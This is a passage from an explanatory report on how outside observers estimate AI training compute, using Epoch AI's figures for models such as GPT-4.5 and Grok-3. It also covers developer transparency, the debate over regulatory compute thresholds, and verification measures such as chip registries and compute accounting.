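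Epoch AI's other remarks fit the hardware figure better than they fit its list's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. The list's entry for Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model, although the list puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about seven times as much. In September 2025 Epoch AI used $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and said in a footnote that it expected the real cost to be somewhat below Grok 4's $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of peak throughput, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $90 million.

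The same article calls it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5. The hardware figure easily supports that claim, but the figure on the list does not. If GPT-5 used exactly 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the list's estimate for GPT-4.5 has a 90% interval of 10x, the chance that GPT-4.5 used more is only about 57%.

An observer who needs a number for GPT-4.5 should therefore use roughly 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The benchmark estimate could be low because GPT-4.5 was less efficient than the models Epoch AI used to fit the curves. It would have needed to be only a quarter as efficient, which is well within the normal spread. The hardware estimate is also uncertain because part of the cluster may have done other work and other sites may have contributed to the training. Both figures are estimates, so neither can be used to test the other.

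The choice of estimate also changes the number of models counted as above a compute threshold, a count that a regulator might make. According to Epoch AI, Grok-3 was the first model in its data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. With the hardware figure, GPT-4.5, released the same month, would also be above 10^26 FLOP.

### What the figures rest on

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI's list contained 33 models. Epoch AI labels nine of its estimates high-precision, but none of these is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which together account for 19 of the 33. Eight models, all from OpenAI and Google, have no compute estimate. The entries below describe the kind of evidence behind some of the best-known figures.

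| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Secondhand reports about chips and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Number of parameters and amount of data |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Anthropic's comments about cost |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
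| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Training time, available hardware, and statements by xAI and Elon Musk |

These entries can't be added to R1 as test cases because the list gives only the current figure for each model, not the date of the first estimate. Many of the estimates also rest on company statements, so comparing them with those statements would prove little. The high-precision label for Grok-3 means that the details were available, not that anyone outside xAI had confirmed them.

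Sometimes one estimate depends on another. Inflection, a smaller developer, said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, Inflection-2.5 would have used 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But the company had reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for Inflection-2.5 to the same figure. If Inflection-2.5 used at least that much and the 40% is right, GPT-4 would have used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate. The two figures are close, which is reassuring if Inflection knew how much compute OpenAI had used, but it may have relied on an outside estimate itself.

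The hardware figure for GPT-4.5 is based partly on satellite images, which Epoch AI used to analyze a Microsoft cluster in Arizona. This makes GPT-4.5 the closest real counterpart to the example campus. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training compute, so the method remains untested in the case where a test would be most useful.

### Accuracy, bias and calibration

The R1 estimate was off by a factor of 3 to 5 in cost and chip-hours, and the seven benchmark estimates were off by a factor of about 2 on average. The example campus's 80% range, a factor of 4.5, is therefore not obviously too pessimistic. An error of a factor of 4.9 falls just outside that range, but about one error in five should fall outside an 80% range.

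More of the errors are overestimates than underestimates. Epoch AI overestimated R1 and five of the seven benchmark results. That could easily be luck, since seven coin tosses give five or more heads 23% of the time. There is a better reason to expect overestimates when an estimate starts from a data center, because a developer can use fewer chips than it has, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

Seven comparisons are too few to show whether the stated intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Two of the seven benchmark errors exceed a factor of 3, and none exceeds 10. If "Low-precision" corresponds to "Likely", all seven fall inside the interval. That is consistent with 90% coverage, but it would also happen about one time in five if coverage were only 80%. Rejecting 80% coverage at the usual 5% level would take 14 estimates, all inside their intervals. Epoch AI gave no interval for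 R1, saying only that it felt its estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low. A 10x interval would have contained the cost and the chip-hours, but perhaps not the FLOP.

Epoch AI also has a check that uses many more models. Among the largest models since 2018 for which chip speed, number of chips and training time were all known, the product of the three grew by a factor of 4.27 a year. Estimated training compute for the wider group of largest models grew by a factor of 4.17 a year. The close match suggests that the estimates haven't drifted over time. A constant error wouldn't show up, because growth would look the same if every estimate were double the true value. The two growth rates also aren't independent, because many of the compute figures come from the same hardware details. Epoch AI left utilization out of the comparison because it considers its utilization data poor.

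### What developers disclose now

Developers have become less open about training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though part of the drop may come from new questions and a different set of companies. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about it.

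Nine of the index's questions concern computing. They cover most of what an outside observer tries to infer, including the compute, hardware and duration of the final run, the energy it consumed, and how the company divides its chips among teams. If a developer answered them, much of the chain of estimates would be unnecessary. In many cases, observers also can't calculate compute from a model's parameters and training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself.

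Some companies no longer disclose details they used to give. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP for its model and an energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kWh. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak and drawing full power, the run would have needed about 640,000 kWh. This estimate uses Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.82 for an H100 server and a PUE of 1.2. It falls within the reported range, so the compute and energy figures are consistent with each other. In 2025 the company disclosed neither figure, even though it still had one of the three highest scores.

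New laws had not visibly changed this by the end of 2025. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they published more about topics like usage policies. California had only recently passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Notifications under the EU's AI Act go to the European Commission, so a company can comply without publishing a compute figure.

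Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists models the index assessed, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Neither that list nor Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes a model from 2026, so they can't show whether a developer has since published the training compute of a closed frontier model, or whether the EU and California rules have begun to produce public figures.

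## What the estimate can support, and what information narrows it

The estimate for the example campus supports statements about the site's capacity much better than statements about the model trained there.

### Limits, changes and comparisons

An upper limit on training compute is fairly easy to defend, because the observer doesn't need to know how the developer used the campus. Suppose the campus had been running for 200 days when its tenant released a model. At 60% of peak speed, which real runs rarely exceed, the whole campus could have performed 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. The errors in power and chips combine to a factor of 1.7, so the observer can be about 90% confident that the campus contributed no more than 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP to the model. A claim that the campus alone had trained a model with 10^29 FLOP would be implausible, since the run would have taken more than four years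 even at the upper end of the estimated speed. The limit doesn't cover compute from other campuses, or compute used to train an older base model elsewhere.

Changes at one site are also fairly easy to measure because the observer makes the same assumptions before and after. If an owner adds a second building identical to the first, the observer will correctly estimate that the site's power has doubled, even if the estimate for each building is 40% too high. Changes in computing capacity are less certain. When Google's Omaha site grew from two buildings to three, its IT power rose by half, but its estimated computing capacity more than doubled because the new building has faster chips. An observer who measured the growth in power correctly but missed the change of chips would have badly underestimated the growth in computing capacity.

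Comparing two sites works for a similar reason. An error that raises both estimates by the same factor disappears when the observer divides one by the other. If Epoch AI's allowance for other IT equipment is too small, for example, the chip counts of both sites are too high, but the ratio between them is right. If both estimates have an error factor of k, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

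(ln of the ratio's error factor)² = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (ln k)²

The estimate of the example campus's achieved speed has an error factor of 1.8. If the estimate for a second campus has errors that are just as large but uncorrelated with the first, the ratio of the two speeds has an error factor of 2.3. That factor falls to 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5, and the errors cancel completely if it is 1.

Estimates for two campuses with the same owner, chips and software probably share most of their errors in chips and utilization. If they share all of them, only the errors in power remain, and the ratio of the campuses' speeds has an error factor of 1.6. An observer who estimates that one campus is twice as fast as the other can then be about 97% confident that it is the faster one.

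This advantage mostly disappears when the observer compares the training runs at the two campuses. One developer may have used a tenth of its site and the other all of it, so the observer cannot expect those errors to match. With a combined error factor of 4 for each run's duration and share of the site, the ratio of training compute has an error factor of 7.5. The error factor for the ratio of effective compute is about 27, because two models can differ widely in efficiency even if they come from the same developer.

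A particular model's capability is the hardest thing to estimate. A range of 31% to 69% around a predicted exam score of 50% is too wide for most decisions.

### Crossing a compute threshold

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order that is no longer in force required reports on models above 10^26. Whether an observer can tell that a run crossed such a threshold depends on how far the estimate is from it:

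standard deviations above the threshold = ln(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ 1.18

The 1.18 is the standard deviation that corresponds to the error factor of 4.5 for training compute. The example run's estimate is 10.8 times the 10^26 FLOP threshold, or 2.0 standard deviations above it, which gives a 98% chance that the run exceeded the threshold. The chance is above 99.9% for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only 53% for 10^27 FLOP.

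The chance that effective compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP is lower, about 90%, because the error in efficiency widens the range. That figure also depends on the choice of reference model.

All of these probabilities assume that the campus hosted a large run. If there is a 10% chance that it didn't, the 98% becomes 88% and the 53% becomes 47%. If the campus achieved 21% of its peak speed, as in Nvidia's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3, rather than the assumed 35%, the chances would be 94% for 10^26 and 36% for 10^27.

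With an error factor of 4.5, an observer can tell with 90% confidence whether the true value is above a threshold only if the estimate is at least 4.5 times the threshold or less than the threshold divided by 4.5. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, any estimate between 2.2 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP is too close to the threshold for that confidence.

Many models are in a similar position with respect to the EU's threshold. Besides the 33 models on its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI identified 22 that it believed to be below 10^25 FLOP but couldn't rule out. For some of the 22, the estimate's range included the threshold. For others, such as the video models Kling and Seedance, Epoch AI had too little information to estimate compute at all, but the models performed well enough that a large run was possible. Of the 25 models above the threshold that have a compute figure, 19 are within a factor of 4.5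 of it. Epoch AI knows some of those figures better than an observer would know the example run's, and it could also study released models and their test scores, so someone with only satellite images would have more doubtful cases.

Such an observer would also miss many runs entirely. Under the example's assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP lasting 100 days needs about 6,600 GB200 chips and 14 MW of IT power, and a site that small is easy to miss. An estimate from a large campus can therefore support the claim that a particular run crossed 10^26 FLOP, but not that no other run did.

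### The dispute over compute thresholds

Knowing that a run crossed a threshold is useful to a regulator only if training compute is evidence of capability or risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no agreement on this. Some researchers consider compute thresholds desirable if regulators use them well, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

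Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue for using training compute thresholds as an initial filter, because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. These correlations are imperfect, and the paper calls compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and a developer who uses less of it to avoid regulation normally ends up with a weaker model. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also spare small companies from regulation, since that much compute costs about $70 million by the paper's estimate.

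Under their proposal, crossing the threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They point out that the EU already uses a similar simple filter for online platforms, which have extra duties once they reach 45 million monthly users. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue more broadly for regulating AI through compute because it is detectable and quantifiable, governments can deny people access to it, and few companies supply the chips.

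Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relation between compute and risk changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did much worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, and the best scores of small models on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. The US order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models, and one model soon exceeded it sixfold but did not appear clearly riskier than earlier models.

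Hooker's comparisons of large and small models are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are based on parameter counts, not compute. A smaller model can take as much compute to train as a larger one, as Chinchilla did.

Her objection that thresholds overlook improvements made after pre-training is stronger, and has become more so since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. In an article written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so total training FLOP would hardly differ between the two models. Yet together with longer reasoning, that training raised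 the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 48% to 77%, and on MATH Level 5 from 50% to 95%.

The total can also omit work that affects the result. Developers train separate reward models to grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI notes that the rules don't count the compute this takes. The US order also left out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 was equal to about a quarter of its pre-training compute. Even so, the article concludes that compute can help identify the models that deserve scrutiny, since the best models will probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most on it.

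Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training-compute threshold could match models above it if its users let it compute for longer. The gains level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra computing. A threshold that included this computing would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold imposes duties on computing after training, and proposes keeping training thresholds only as a first screen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also advises against using training compute alone.

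Heim and Koessler would accept that last piece of advice, so the dispute is largely about how much regulators should rely on a threshold. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much training compute as models at the 5th. A threshold used to separate models across that range can tolerate an error factor of 6.4 in algorithmic efficiency. But if regulators treated a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP as dangerous and one at 0.9 × 10^25 as safe, differences in efficiency would make the distinction almost meaningless. The evidence therefore supports using a threshold to decide which models to examine, but it supports Hooker's case against using one to decide which models are safe.

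The claim that outsiders can verify training compute holds for a cloud provider with records of chip use, but it is weaker for an observer outside the data center, whose estimate has an error factor of 4.5.

Hooker's proposal would also be hard for outsiders to carry out. She would replace the fixed compute threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Finding the percentile requires a compute figure for every model, but even Epoch AI has none for several leading models.

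A fixed threshold becomes outdated, but it isn't clear whether it should rise or fall. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, which is a reason to raise the threshold if regulators can't examine that many models. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by 3x to 60x a year, which is a reason to lower it.

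The range Barnett cites is wide enough to change which sites matter. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a 100-day training run to reach it needs 14 MW under the example's assumptions. A year later, it would need 4.6 MW at the slow rate and 0.23 MW, or about 110 chips, at the fast one. Satellite images would be of little use for finding a site of either size. Barnett concludes that if the compute needed keeps falling, regulating AI through compute will probably stop working at some point, for example when a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

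Better estimates of compute can't settle the rest of the dispute. Two models with the same capability can pose different risks if only one has safeguards, and how much regulation should cost companies is a political question.

### What more information would reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes a "large leap" from locating a data center to determining how it is used. The errors for the example campus fit that description. The table adds one kind of information at a time, assuming each is complete and true.

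| What the observer knows | Error factor for training compute | Error factor for effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outside estimate | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| The number and type of chips | 4.1 | 10.3 |
| Also the share and duration of the run | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Also the utilization | None | 6.4 |

A chip registry would provide the information in the second row. It would list who owns which chips and perhaps where they are, so nobody would have to infer the chip generation from an opening date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check locations. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, which requires no new technology. Or a future chip's rough location could be inferred from how quickly it responds to servers around the world, provided that nobody can extract the secret keys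 that identify the chips.

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centers but rely more on chips, for four reasons. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so the size of any single building is less informative. Unknown data centers may be hard to detect. Chips are closer to the activity that governments want to regulate, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. The first reason is especially important for estimates like the one for the example campus, which treats a single site as the unit. Barnett adds that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, so a registry that starts late will have gaps.

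A registry would also reduce the uncertainty about missing sites, which more detail about known sites cannot do. But it would not show how the chips are used, and the error factor for training compute would fall only from 4.5 to 4.1.

Declared workloads would narrow the estimate far more. Under the framework of Baker and colleagues, organizations with thousands of AI chips would declare what they own and how they use it, including the models, data and training code. Inspectors would check that the declarations are accurate and that nothing large is missing. If both are true, the observer would learn which model the campus trained, when, and on how many chips.

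Checking that nothing is missing requires what both reports call compute accounting. The campus's 144,000 chips provide about 346 million chip-hours in 100 days. At 35% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 16 million chip-hours, less than 5% of that total. To rule out an undeclared run of this size, inspectors would have to account for more than 95% of the chips' time. To rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP, they would have to account for only a little over half. Compute accounting at one site doesn't show what a developer did elsewhere.

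Run logs would record utilization and interruptions, and help inspectors test the declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could declare intermediate results of the computation, and inspectors could repeat parts of it to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart point out that this check needs a data center that both sides trust with secret models and code. They also describe a secure processor next to each AI chip that saves snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared workload. They consider one version promising because engineers could probably design and test it in under two years and fit it to existing chips. With complete logs, the remaining disagreement about training compute would mostly be about what to count. The logs would not record how much capability the developer got from each operation.

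Inspecting the training code and data would partly help narrow the estimate. The number of parameters and tokens would give an independent check on the logs, and the code would show whether the developer started from an existing base model, distilled a larger one or used synthetic data. Reading the code would not show how good the model is, but an inspector could train small models with the same code and data and extrapolate, as Meta did for Llama 3. This might reduce the error in efficiency considerably, but it would take time and a lot of cooperation.

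Developers are unlikely to hand over their code openly. Baker and colleagues propose secure hardware that runs an agreed test on secret material and releases only the result, perhaps just a pass or fail. They expect attackers could break existing versions.

An inspector who can test a model directly can judge its capability without most of the chain, including the estimates of training compute and efficiency. Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties: making sure the developer provides the right model, keeping the test secure for both sides, and designing tests that measure the right thing. The first two are engineering problems, and Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential testing with Anthropic and the organization OpenMined. The third is harder, because the choice of tools and scoring rules can change a result as much as it did for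 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A test also reveals little about how the developer trained the model, and it can't be run until the model exists. Information about training compute is available earlier, which is one of the reasons Heim and Koessler prefer compute as a first filter.

Most of these proposals are not ready to use, and Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research first. Staff interviews and whistleblower programs could start much sooner. A single reliable statement about which model a campus trained, and when, would narrow the estimate more than a perfect count of the campus's chips. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images less robust and give them only a supplementary role. Barnett sees a use for them at sensitive sites, such as military data centers, where a government may refuse to admit inspectors. Together with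 records of power equipment and chip deliveries, images could help show whether chips have gone to an unmonitored facility, but not what the chips are computing.
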